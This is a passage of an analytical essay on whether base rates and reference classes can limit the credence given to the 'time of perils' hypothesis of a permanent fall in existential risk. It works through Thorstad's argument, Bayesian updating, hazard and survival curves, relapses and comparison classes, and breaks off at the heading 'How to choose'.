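# Can base rates limit how much credence to give a permanent fall in existential risk?

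## The claim of a permanent fall and the argument that it starts out improbable

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse of civilization or a tyranny that can never be ended. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys philosophers' rival definitions, some of which are based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. The disagreement matters little for the question of how the risk changes over time, because most of the models in use treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction.

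The hazard is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given century, if humanity has survived until then. Several well-known estimates of the present risk are high. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He attributes nearly all of this to human activity, and puts the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes at about one in ten thousand a century. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes the conclusions people draw from such figures, collects these estimates in *High risk, low reward*.

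Some writers who accept figures of this size also expect the danger to pass. According to the time of perils hypothesis, the hazard is high now, but if humanity survives, it will soon drop to a very low level (the floor) and stay there. The hypothesis therefore excludes a relapse, which is a return to a high level after a fall.

### From Sagan to Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) listed dangers that people had recently created, including greenhouse gases, ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear weapons and biological warfare combined with molecular biology. He concluded that for the first time a species on Earth had become able to wipe itself out. He then imagined the same progression on many planets, from life to intelligence to science and then to enormously powerful technologies. Some civilizations limit what their members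 may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. He thought the survivors would have to spread into space because impacts threaten every planet in the long run.

Sagan described this scenario without assigning it a probability. He also thought it likely that people had yet to discover other dangers of their own making, some perhaps more serious. That belief is hard to reconcile with a permanent fall in risk unless something will restrain the later dangers too.

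In the same chapter, Sagan answered an early relative of the base-rate objection. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had argued that people should assume they live at no special moment in the life of their species. From this assumption and the age of the species alone, Gott inferred with 97.5% confidence that humans will last no more than about eight million years. Sagan accepted that such a principle must apply very widely, but replied that the present is special in a way that directly affects survival, because humanity can now for the first time both destroy itself and leave the Earth. He therefore thought that the short-term prospects were worse than Gott had calculated, and that the long-term prospects were better if humanity survived. Defenders of the hypothesis still argue this way, giving a specific reason to depart from what typical cases suggest. But a reason to think that this century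 is unusual does not by itself show that the danger will end, and Sagan admitted that he did not know whether the new weapons would hasten extinction more than spaceflight would delay it.

Ord quotes Sagan on the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. He hopes that humanity will close it and reach existential security, a state where existential risk "is low and stays low". Both conditions matter, and *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, points out that even a very low risk makes a catastrophe practically certain if it stays constant for long enough. At a risk of one in a thousand per century, humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another million years, while at one in a million per century it has about a 99% chance. Carl Shulman is more definite than Ord about the timing. According to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, he thinks it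 quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives.

### Why the credence matters

The value of lowering risk today depends on how much risk remains in later centuries. Suppose a programme cuts this century's hazard by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and changes nothing later. If the hazard stays at 20% in every future century, then by Thorstad's calculation in *High risk, low reward* the programme is worth a tenth of one century of human life, because the people it saves face the same danger in each later century. If the danger lasts only two centuries and the hazard then drops to a floor of one in ten thousand, the same programme is worth about 160 centuries, though with twenty dangerous centuries the figure is three. Because an early fall adds so much value, advocates of work on existential risk often rely on the time of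 perils hypothesis, that the hazard is high now but will fall permanently, as Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes in *Charting the precipice*. Even a small credence in the hypothesis can therefore matter a great deal. The break-even credence is the credence at which the hypothesis contributes as much expected value to risk reduction as all its rivals together. In the example, with a permanent 20% hazard as the only rival, it is about one in 1,600, and a lower floor would reduce it further.

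### Thorstad's argument from typical trajectories

In August 2022 Thorstad, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that people who think the hazard is high need the hypothesis if they want to hold that reducing it has astronomical value. He added that the arguments for the hypothesis are too weak to carry this weight, at least when they make no appeal to artificial intelligence. In the discussion that followed he conceded that on many assumptions a credence of one in a million in a strong version of the hypothesis would still give risk reduction an astronomical value. He then gave a reason for starting lower than that. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

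1. On the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk was moderate for a long while, has recently risen and is still rising, will soon drop almost to nothing, and will stay there for ever.
2. Quantities found in nature seldom follow such a course.
3. So a person who has heard no specific reason why existential risk should fall and stay low ought to give the hypothesis very little credence: less than one in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion.
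4. Any higher credence must therefore come from an argument for the hypothesis, since it cannot come from the prior.

Step 1 depends heavily on the words "for ever". Thorstad compares two forecasts. In the first, existential risk drops by four orders of magnitude within 200 years and never rises again. In the second, it drops just as far but occasionally returns to today's level or higher, which makes the expected value of the future much smaller. Unless superintelligent AI is involved, he finds the second forecast easier to support, because people will keep inventing new destructive technologies and careless leaders will keep gaining control of them.

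Step 2 has the least support. Thorstad does not list the quantities he has in mind, or report how many of them rose, how many of those later fell and how many stayed down. He claims only that this trajectory is not the most common one, but a trajectory can be far from the most common and still occur in one case out of twenty. Getting from "uncommon" to "less than one in a million" requires a very large set of comparison cases or some further argument. In 2022 he supplied neither, beyond the fair remark that there are plenty of claims to which people would give a prior lower than one in a billion.

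Three years later, Thorstad (2025) came closer to a further argument in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He describes the version of the hypothesis behind very high estimates of value, in which risk is 10–20% this century, drops quickly within a few centuries by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and then stays low without exception for something like a million or a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give this conjunction a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. Countless strong claims about the far future are mutually incompatible, so most of them must have very low probabilities. His example is the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is a prisoner forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, to which he would give a probability below 10^-100.

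The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that the time of perils hypothesis is one of the improbable claims. Among a thousand mutually exclusive claims, at most nine can have a probability above 10%, and one of them could still have a probability of 90%. Working out which claims are probable requires information about them, such as how often comparable quantities have fallen and stayed down. The newer argument therefore does not remove the need for the missing count.

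Thorstad allows that somebody may produce a good argument for the hypothesis, and says that nobody can rule this out by reflection alone. He wants its defenders to make that argument, but too often they only describe how small a probability would be enough for them. In *High risk, low reward*, the fuller journal version of his case, he leaves out typical trajectories. He examines the hopes that people place in growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space, and finds them inconclusive. He again sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks.

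### Priors, base rates and evidence

Steps 3 and 4 use some ideas from probability theory that are easier to see in a small example. A man who has smoked for twenty years says he has quit for good, and his sister wonders how far to believe him. Suppose that of every 100 smokers who try to quit, 5 never smoke again. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The smokers who try to quit are her reference class, the set of cases with which she compares his. The base rate is the frequency of the outcome in that class, which is 5%. A prior is the credence that somebody holds before taking a particular piece of evidence or argument into account. If she knows nothing else relevant, 5% is a sensible prior.

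A year later her brother has not touched a cigarette. Everyone who gives up for good gets through the first year, so the probability of this evidence is 1 if he has really stopped. Suppose that one in ten of those who will eventually start again also gets through a year. The evidence is then ten times more probable if he has stopped for good than if he has not, and this ratio, 10, is the Bayes factor. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a credence in the light of evidence, is simplest when one writes it in terms of odds, that is, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

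odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

A prior of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 19, which is a credence of 10/29, or about 34%.

The choice of reference class can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose the brother had gone to a clinic where one patient in five gives up for good. Had his sister compared him with those patients, she would have started at odds of 1 to 4 and ended at 10 to 4, a credence of about 71%. (This assumes that the patients who fail are no better than other smokers at lasting a year.)

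The same rule applies to arguments. An argument's Bayes factor is the probability that somebody would find an argument this good if the hypothesis were true, divided by the probability if it were false. Step 3 therefore requires strong arguments for a permanent fall. They need a combined Bayes factor of about 10,000 to raise a credence from one in a million to one in a hundred, and about ten million to raise it that far from one in a billion.

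### Three things a bound could be

A writer who claims that base rates limit the credence in a permanent fall could mean that they limit the prior, which is the credence someone holds before looking at any specific argument for the hypothesis. The sister's 5% was a limit of this kind, and she still reached 34%.

A limit on the final credence is a much stronger claim, because it has to hold after all the arguments have been considered. It therefore requires a cap on the Bayes factor as well as a low prior. For example, if the prior odds are at most one to a million and the available arguments have a combined Bayes factor of at most 100, the final odds are at most one to ten thousand.

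The writer could also mean only that the burden of proof is on whoever claims a permanent fall. This doesn't require a numerical prior, and would be reasonable even if the prior were 10%.

In 2022 Thorstad gave the prior a number and drew a conclusion from it about the burden of proof, but he did not claim that the final credence has to stay below one in a million. In the same discussion, he used a credence of one in 100,000 to illustrate how doubt about the hypothesis lowers the value of reducing risk. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* he separates two premises that together would limit the final credence. Antecedent Implausibility is the premise that the claim deserves a low prior, and Insufficient Evidence is the premise that the existing arguments should not move anyone far from that prior. A count of past cases can support the first premise but gives much less support to the second, which depends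 on how good the particular arguments are. Critics have disputed the size of the prior because everyone in the debate already grants that the risk has risen. They have also disputed its importance, with the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell holding that even a 1% credence would be enough for high stakes.

To set or judge such a limit, one first has to write the hypothesis as a curve with a present height, a date for the fall, a floor and a length of time without relapse. The next step is to choose a reference class and record what harmful quantities have done after rising and how the risk of dying out changes with age. One then turns these records into a probability, allowing for how few cases there may be, and removes the part of the improbability that is due to the rise. The result can be compared with the break-even credence. It can also be used to work out how large a Bayes factor the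 case for a permanent fall would need, and whether the arguments for it are close to that strong.

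## Write the hypothesis as a curve

"Existential risk will fall for good" is too vague to compare with past cases. Counting how often harmful quantities have fallen at all would give a very different number from counting how often they have fallen ten-thousandfold and stayed down for a thousand years. Before looking for a base rate, one has to decide how far the hazard is supposed to fall, by when, and how long it is supposed to stay down.

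The usual definitions don't specify how low the risk falls or how long it stays there. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad writes only that the risk will drop to "a low level", and Rethink Priorities uses the same phrase in a report on the value of reducing extinction risk. In one of the report's worked examples, the risk is 0.22% a year for a hundred years and 0.01% a year after that, a fall from about 20% a century to about 1%. This fits the description of a drop to a low level, but at 1% a century, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting another 10,000 years after the drop, and practically no chance of lasting a million.

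### The parameters

Thorstad's equations are more exact than his wording. They use three parameters:

- r, the hazard in each century of the dangerous period
- N, the length of the dangerous period in centuries
- r_l, the floor, which is the hazard in every later century

The size of the drop is r divided by r_l, which writers usually give in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A fifth quantity, T, is the number of centuries the floor lasts. Thorstad's model omits T because its floor lasts forever, but many people who expect a fall would not claim that the floor is permanent.

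To survive t centuries, humanity has to survive each of them in turn. If h₁ is the hazard in the first century, h₂ the hazard in the second and so on, the chance of surviving all t is

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_t)

On the time of perils hypothesis, for any t greater than N, this becomes

S(t) = (1 − r)^N × (1 − r_l)^(t − N)

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* explains that when the chance of survival is plotted on a logarithmic scale, a constant hazard gives a straight line whose slope depends on the hazard, and each change of hazard starts a new segment. On this plot, the hypothesis is a steep line lasting N centuries, followed by one that is almost flat.

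The factor (1 − r)^N is the chance of surviving the dangerous period. At a hazard of 20% per century, it is 64% for two centuries, 11% for ten, and about one in 70,000 for fifty. The hypothesis is only about how large the hazard will be if humanity survives that period. It could therefore be true even if humanity is almost certainly doomed, so credence in it is not credence that humanity will have a long future. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) gives an example in which humanity becomes safe once it has developed every feasible technology, but has to survive 500 dangerous ones on the way. If each carries an independent 1% risk of extinction, the chance of reaching safety is below 1%.

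A constant hazard followed by a sudden drop is a simplification. Rethink Priorities also models a risk that decays exponentially towards a floor. For a curve like that, N can be the number of centuries before the hazard first falls below a stated level.

### Thorstad's strong version

*Epistemics (Part 10)* gives a version specific enough to calculate with. It sets r at 10–20%, N at a few centuries and T at 10,000 to ten million centuries (a million to a billion years). Risk falls by four or five orders of magnitude, to a floor between one in a million and one in 50,000 per century. If the dangerous period lasts three centuries, humanity has a 51–73% chance of reaching the floor, and from there an 82–99% chance of lasting a million years.

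This floor is below Ord's estimate of natural risk alone. If humanity removed every danger of its own making but did nothing about asteroids and supervolcanoes, the hazard would fall from 20% to 0.01%, a little over three orders of magnitude, and would still be 5 to 100 times higher than the strong version allows. The strong version therefore requires natural risk to fall as well, or to be much smaller already than Ord thinks. Some writers avoid this difficulty by setting a floor only for human-made risk, which is a different claim and easier to satisfy. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) defines its hazard this way, and cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. That limit is about 1.1 in 10,000 a century, close to Ord's figure.

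Another problem with the billion-year end of Thorstad's range is that humanity would be very unlikely to reach it. With a floor of one in a million per century, the chance of surviving ten million centuries is about one in 22,000, and with a floor of one in 50,000 it is less than one in 10^86. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting a billion years, the hazard would have to be as low as 1.6 in a million per century (the exact figure is about 1.8). For an even chance, the floor would have to be about 7 in 100 million, which is six and a half orders of magnitude below 20%. The claim that the hazard will stay at one in 50,000 for a billion years is still coherent, because the hazard in any century is conditional on humanity having survived until then. But humanity would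 reach very few of those centuries. Anyone counting on a billion-year future needs a much lower floor than the one in the strong version, and so a stronger hypothesis.

### Weaker versions

Thorstad allows that some versions of the hypothesis may be more plausible than this one. The table below gives humanity's chance of lasting another million years at each of several floors, once it has reached that floor.

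| Version | Floor per century | Chance of a further million years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong version, falling from 10% by five orders of magnitude | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Strong version, falling from 20% by four orders of magnitude | 1 in 50,000 | 82% |
| Human-made risk ends, natural risk stays at Ord's estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| Sittler's example, falling from 10% after a thousand years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
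| Rethink Priorities' example, if its later risk continued | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10^43 |

It helps to treat the figures as limits, so that the hazard falls to at most r_l within at most N centuries and stays there for at least T. Many versions then imply weaker ones. If the hazard stays below one in 50,000 for a million years, it also stays below one in 1,000 for the first ten thousand of them. The strong version therefore implies that a thousand years from now the hazard will be as low as Sittler's floor, but his example does not imply the strong version. For some pairs, neither version implies the other. Rethink Priorities' curve has a far higher floor than the strong version, so it does not imply the strong version. But it reaches that floor after a single century, so a person who expects the great fall to take three centuries can accept the strong version and reject Rethink Priorities'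 curve.

A claim cannot be more probable than anything it implies. The strong claim implies the weak one, that the hazard will be lower in a thousand years than it is today. A base rate for the weak claim, such as how often harmful quantities fall at all, therefore limits the credence that base rates can support for the strong claim, provided both use the same reference class. It does not show how far below that limit the strong claim belongs. A low credence in the strong claim is also no reason to doubt the weak one, since someone can consistently give the weak claim a 50% credence and the strong claim one in a million.

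Reading the figures as limits also affects Thorstad's point that most strong claims about the far future must be improbable because they exclude one another. Floors of exactly one in 50,000 and exactly one in 60,000 exclude each other, and with enough such alternatives each would get very little credence, but the claim that the floor is *at most* one in 50,000 includes both.

Rethink Priorities generalises the hypothesis differently. On its great filters hypothesis, humanity will face one or more periods of unusually high extinction risk, and the risk will be low the rest of the time. Later dangerous periods might come when humanity has to escape the dying sun, or if it meets powerful and hostile aliens. The time of perils hypothesis is the special case with only one such period. Rethink Priorities calls the general version more plausible, and it can't be less probable, since the special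 case implies it. But the general version is also much less reassuring, because it allows the risk to rise again after it falls.

### What it takes to survive for ever

"For good" could mean that the hazard never rises again, or that humanity never dies out. The first does not guarantee the second, because at any constant floor above zero the chance of surviving t centuries is (1 − r_l)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. The expected number of centuries survived is the sum of these chances:

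(1 − r_l) + (1 − r_l)² + (1 − r_l)³ + … = (1 − r_l)/r_l

For a small floor, this is nearly 1/r_l. Sittler calculates that a floor of 1% gives 99 centuries. A floor of one in 100,000 gives about 100,000 centuries, or ten million years.

To have any chance of surviving for ever, humanity needs a hazard that keeps falling, and falls fast enough. The exact condition is that the hazards of all future centuries add up to a finite number (and that none of them is 100%). Two short steps show why:

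1. For any hazard h, 1 − h is no greater than e^(−h). The chance of surviving t centuries is therefore no greater than e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_t)). If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, this chance goes to zero.
2. If the sum is finite, there must be some century after which all the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in any of those later centuries is then also less than one half. Humanity has a positive chance of reaching that century, and from there a better than even chance of never having a catastrophe.

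Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the condition for a hazard that varies continuously. They call the area under the hazard curve the cumulative risk, X. The probability of surviving for ever is e^(−X), which is positive only if X is finite. For example, a hazard that starts at 20% and halves every century sums to 0.4, and gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving for ever.

Existential risk can fall forever and still make catastrophe certain, if the hazard summed over all time is infinite. In *What is existential security*, Michael Aird writes that existential security requires a risk that either trends downwards indefinitely or is extremely low and roughly stable. Even a very low risk eventually ends in catastrophe if it stays stable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which improving safety divides the hazard by (1 + t)² while advancing technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k.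 If k is 0.5, the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t)^1.5 and the total is finite. If k is 1.5, the hazard falls as 1/√(1 + t), so the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A hazard proportional to 1/t, which can arise when survivors grow more confident because they have survived, also has an infinite total, though the total grows only logarithmically.

The strong version doesn't meet the finite-sum condition if its floor is constant and lasts for ever. A hazard can also meet the condition without falling as quickly as the strong version requires. For example, a hazard that starts at 20% per century and halves every ten centuries has a finite sum and gives humanity about a 4% chance of surviving for ever, but it takes more than 13,000 years to fall by four orders of magnitude. A hypothesis that includes both a quick fall and a chance of unending survival therefore has to state each separately.

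### What a relapse costs

Thorstad found it easier to support a forecast in which the hazard falls but now and then returns to today's level. The difference this makes is easy to underestimate. Take a floor of one in 100,000. The chance of lasting 10,000 centuries is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. Now let the hazard return to 10% for one century in every hundred. Over the same million years humanity has to survive a hundred such centuries, and its chance of doing so is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. (Including the small risk in the other 9,900 centuries brings it down to 2.4 in 100,000.)

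On this curve the hazard is at its floor 99% of the time, so a historian who picked a century at random would very probably find it safe. But one century at 10% is about as dangerous as a million years at the floor, so the relapses account for nearly all of the risk. A single relapse in a million years reduces the chance of survival from 90% to 81%, and ten reduce it to 32%. The height of the relapses matters too. A hundred returns to 1% instead of 10% would leave about a 33% chance of survival.

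A relapse could happen without a new weapon. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might well be lower than today's, but people would have to face the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again, and if such shocks happened often enough, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

To find a base rate, we therefore need to record how often a quantity went back up, how far, and for how long, rather than the share of time it spent at a low level.

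### A checklist for a stated version

A statement of the hypothesis is precise enough to be given a credence if it answers these questions:

1. Does the hazard cover extinction only or every existential catastrophe, and does it include natural causes?
2. What is the hazard now, and is the figure per year or per century?
3. By what date will the fall be complete?
4. What is the highest hazard that would still count as the floor?
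5. For how many centuries must the floor hold?
6. How high and how long would a rise have to be to count as a relapse, and how many relapses are allowed?
7. Is the claim only about the hazard that survivors would face, or also that humanity will survive to face it?

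## Choose what to compare existential risk with

Once the hypothesis has exact figures, we can ask how often similar things have happened. But existential risk is at once a quantity that changes over time, a harm that people want to reduce, a product of technology and a chance of dying out. Each description puts it in a different reference class, and permanent falls may be common in one class and almost unknown in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

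### The reference class problem

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn explained the problem with examples from insurance. To estimate the chance that a man's house will burn down, an insurer could use the record of all buildings, of dwelling houses only, or of houses with a lot of wood. The narrower classes resemble the house more closely but have fewer members. Venn advised dropping one attribute at a time to widen the class, and stopping when the loss of resemblance would outweigh the benefit of having more members.

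This works when each class lies inside the next. Venn imagined a harder case, in which living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, belongs to both classes, and neither class contains the other. Venn held that the two figures alone don't settle whether he should go. A guess that the state of his lungs matters more to his health than his place of birth would rely on further knowledge about causes, which neither figure provides.

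Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probabilities as long-run frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Where two classes overlap, as in the Madeira example, he thought no formal rule could decide between them and one should collect more data about the people who belong to both. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* describes assigning single events to classes as perhaps the most difficult problem for his account.

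Neither piece of advice helps much with existential risk. The narrowest relevant class is civilizations that have become able to destroy themselves, and humanity is its only known member. To get any statistics, we have to broaden the class by dropping an attribute. We can drop "civilization" and look at other technological hazards, or drop "technology" and look at other things that die out. These classes overlap, as Venn's did, but nobody can collect data about the overlap.

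Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance, not only those that define probability as frequency. If probability is a ratio of equally possible cases, it depends on how one divides up the cases. If it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, it depends on which set-up one takes the event to belong to. If it is a degree of belief, a theory that requires only consistent credences avoids the problem, but it would permit any credence in a permanent fall, from one in a billion to 99%. Once the theory also requires credences to match known frequencies, it has to specify which frequencies.

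Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, a permanent fall has one probability given that existential risk is a technological hazard and another given that it is a harm people try to reduce, and neither is the single correct probability. He concedes that we must still choose which one to rely on in practice. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. Even if we call a patient's probability a credence, the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should determine it.

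Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when making predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it when estimating one individual's probability. A forecast about humanity's survival is an estimate for one individual.

### Four impersonal classes

The widest comparison class is all measured quantities, which is close to Thorstad's "quantities found in nature". Existential risk shares almost nothing with most of them except that it varies over time. Nobody measures it directly, and it is a probability, so it cannot exceed 100%, unlike rainfall or the height of a tree. There is also no definite way to count the members of the class. The number of rabbits on an island, the number per hectare and the logarithm of each could count as four quantities or as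 one.

Using this class lowers the credence, but how much depends on which members one considers. Quantities that keep oscillating, wander at random or follow a steady trend give little reason to expect a lasting fall after a recent rise. But a pan taken off the stove cools to room temperature and stays there, and things that return to a stable state like this after a brief disturbance are common in nature. People disagree partly about whether existential risk has a stable state to return to, because new technology may have changed that state.

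Harms that people try to reduce, such as infectious diseases, road deaths and pollution, are much closer to existential risk. They respond to laws, research and money, and often come from human activity. Comparing existential risk with them gives a fall a higher probability than comparing it with all quantities does. The main difference is that people usually learn to control these harms by suffering them many times. Engineers learn from crashes and doctors learn from patients, but humanity can't learn from repeated extinctions. Cutting road deaths by 90% would be an extremely good result, while the strong version of the hypothesis requires a cut of at least 99.99%. This class therefore raises the probability of some fall much more than it raises the probability of the strong version.

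Technological hazards resemble existential risk in their cause, since Ord attributes nearly all of the present danger to human activity. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that the mere presence of technology cannot put the risk far above the historical rate, because none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. It recommends looking for technologies that share properties with the causes of past catastrophes, such as the ability to replicate, which engineered pathogens have.

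This is mainly an argument about how high the hazard is now. Someone who accepts a hazard of 20% has decided that the clean record of earlier technologies is a poor guide to new ones, and should hesitate to use the same record to predict a fall. The trend within the class also depends on what is measured. Flying has become much safer per journey, which suggests that people learn to control dangerous machines. But the greatest damage a weapon can do has grown enormously, and people can still build an old weapon after a better one replaces it. Existential risk depends heavily on the worst case, so the record of weapons should count for more here than the record of aircraft, and it is evidence against a permanent fall.

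Species, states and firms match existential risk better than any other class in one respect. For each of them, we can define exactly the quantity that the hypothesis concerns, the chance of ending in a given period after lasting until then. The causes of their ending are less similar to those of existential catastrophe. Species do not plan, and rivals often end a firm or state and take over its customers or territory, while its people live on. "Dying out" also needs a careful definition. A species can disappear by gradually evolving into another, as *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out, and one might not want to call that a catastrophe.

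Extinctions also come in pulses, when species disappear at roughly two to ten times the usual rate. The usual rate returns afterwards, which gives some support for expecting a dangerous period to end. But the pulses recur, so the pattern fits Rethink Priorities' hypothesis of several dangerous periods better than a single time of perils.

### Dangerous episodes in one person's life

In the discussion of Thorstad's argument, one participant suggested comparing humanity with a person whose risk of death has suddenly jumped from about one in 10,000 in some period to about one in five. The comparison has the advantage that people understand such risks well enough to sell life insurance. The participant listed several courses that the risk could plausibly take:

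- With some infectious diseases, it goes up, stays up for a while and then returns to its background level.
- When somebody shoots at a person and misses, it returns to the background level almost as soon as the person gets away. If the bullet hits, it returns some time after the person recovers.
- In Russian roulette, it climbs quickly until the player dies or it drops back. (With one bullet in six chambers and no fresh spin, the risk is one in six on the first pull and one in two on the fifth.)
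- After a supposedly curable cancer, or an infection with lasting effects, it falls but never quite reaches its old level.

Two other patterns seemed very rare. The participant could think of nobody whose risk stays near one in five for many periods in a row, and doubted that even death row prisoners or kamikaze pilots do. Cases where the risk ends up far below its original level were also hard to find. A brush with death could conceivably leave someone much safer than before, but the participant found even a tenfold improvement hard to believe.

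Sustained high risk is rare, which counts against the main rival of the time of perils hypothesis, that the hazard will stay high for as long as humanity lasts. But some of this rarity arises because few people survive such a risk for long. At a risk of one in five per period, only about 1% of people survive twenty periods, so long records would be rare even if many people faced it. Those who do survive probably faced less danger than it seemed. Another participant raised this point and doubted that the observation should change anyone's conclusions, since the people who die matter too.

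Very deep falls are rare, which counts against the strong version of the hypothesis. If humanity behaves like a patient who recovers completely, the hazard should return to the natural level. But the strong version requires the hazard to settle below Ord's estimate of natural risk, and ordinary recoveries don't support that further fall. The participant accepted that this counts somewhat against hopes for a permanently safe future.

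Personal dangers are a flawed comparison for other reasons. Humanity cannot escape its knowledge of weapons the way a person can escape a gunman. Patients also recover with the help of people who are not ill, and humanity has no such outside help. And everyone's risk of death eventually rises with age, so a reference class of human lives contains no case of a risk that stays low for good. The participant conceded that forecasting existential risk 100,000 years ahead might be more like estimating one's chances after being kidnapped by aliens than like making a medical prognosis. The lesson drawn was that a prior should combine several reference classes with some allowance for ignorance, and that starting at odds of 100,000 to one against the hypothesis is too confident.

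### The argument from human aims

Many defenders of the hypothesis would reject the class of all quantities at once, because most quantities in nature fall or rise without anyone caring. The temperature outside a house goes up and down with the weather, but the temperature inside stays near 20°C if someone has installed a thermostat. Applied to existential risk, the argument runs as follows:

1. People generally do not want humanity to die out, and they want even more strongly to avoid huge disasters in their own lifetimes.
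2. These wishes are a stable part of human motivation and could last for millions of years.
3. If people keep trying to reduce something, and have growing means to do so, it is more likely to fall and stay down than something nobody tries to control.
4. Aimless quantities are therefore the wrong class, and a prior drawn from them is too low.

The same reasoning distinguishes the time of perils from Thorstad's time of carols. Hardly anyone wants a future of compulsory Christmas carols, so there is no effort to bring one about comparable to the effort to reduce existential risk.

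The conclusion seems right but limited. People wanted to survive in 1945 too, and both sides grant for the sake of argument that the risk has grown a great deal since then. If the wish to survive did not prevent that rise, a defender of the hypothesis needs a reason to think it will be more effective later, such as better institutions or safer technology. That reason is a specific argument for a fall, and it can't come from the reference class.

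People's aims also conflict. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists coordinated groups of people "seeking resources, land, or power" among the main drivers of past catastrophes, and war is one result. Nobody in such a group has to want a catastrophe. A state that builds a dangerous weapon gets all of the military advantage but shares the risk with the whole world, so it can have good selfish reasons to build the weapon even if every government would prefer a world without it.

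Famine and war both became rarer as causes of mass death in the second half of the twentieth century. The same analysis attributes the decline of famine mainly to better production and storage of food, which could well last, and the decline of war to American dominance, which may be ending. Harms whose reduction benefits everyone are therefore a better guide to a permanent fall than harms whose reduction depends on a balance between rivals. Existential risk includes dangers of both kinds.

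Self-interest would also reduce the risk only up to a point. A hazard of 1% a century is about one in 10,000 a year, which is roughly an American's annual risk of dying in a road accident, and most Americans still drive. People who cared only about their own safety might spend little on reducing existential risk below this level, which is far above the floor in the strong version. To reach that floor, people would have to care a great deal about their distant descendants, or get the extra safety as a by-product of something else they wanted.

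### Inside and outside views

How much should a reference class count against a detailed argument about the case at hand? In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo named the two approaches. Taking the inside view means predicting how a project will go from its plan, its obstacles and the ways it might develop. Taking the outside view means ignoring most of these details and looking at how similar projects turned out.

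Their best-known example is a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of the time they still needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave his own optimistic estimate, but had not thought to apply it. The team finished eight years later.

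Thorstad's appeal to typical trajectories is an outside view, while an argument that humanity will be safe once it has settled other planets is an inside view. An advocate of the outside view would expect that argument to be too optimistic, as the curriculum team was. Detailed stories about the future are persuasive, but each added detail makes them less probable. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* notes that most competitive forecasters begin with historical reference classes for this reason.

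But the curriculum expert could remember several similar teams and how each had ended. In 2010, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were using "outside view" to shut down arguments about cases without such an obvious reference class, where each side can pick the comparison that suits it. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that the phrase had come to include many other methods, such as extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting any claim that sounds strange. He argued that the evidence for using reference classes does not automatically support these other methods, and advised people to name the one they are using.

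This criticism applies to the claim that a permanent fall is not a common trajectory, as long as nobody has counted the trajectories. Without a count, relying on that claim is closer to a general suspicion of strange ideas than to using Kahneman and Lovallo's method.

Defenders of the hypothesis often answer that the present is too unusual for any past record to apply. Past empires usually declined slowly, but none of them had weapons that could destroy a city in seconds, which is a good reason to doubt that a future collapse would be slow. Some past records are still useful, though, because comparing the present with the past is the best way to find out what is new. A Bayesian can use both the past record and the unusual details of the present. The reference class supplies a prior, and the details supply evidence with a Bayes factor. Each detail should count only once. If someone has already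 chosen a favourable class because people try to reduce existential risk, the mere fact that people try is not further evidence for a fall.

### How to choose

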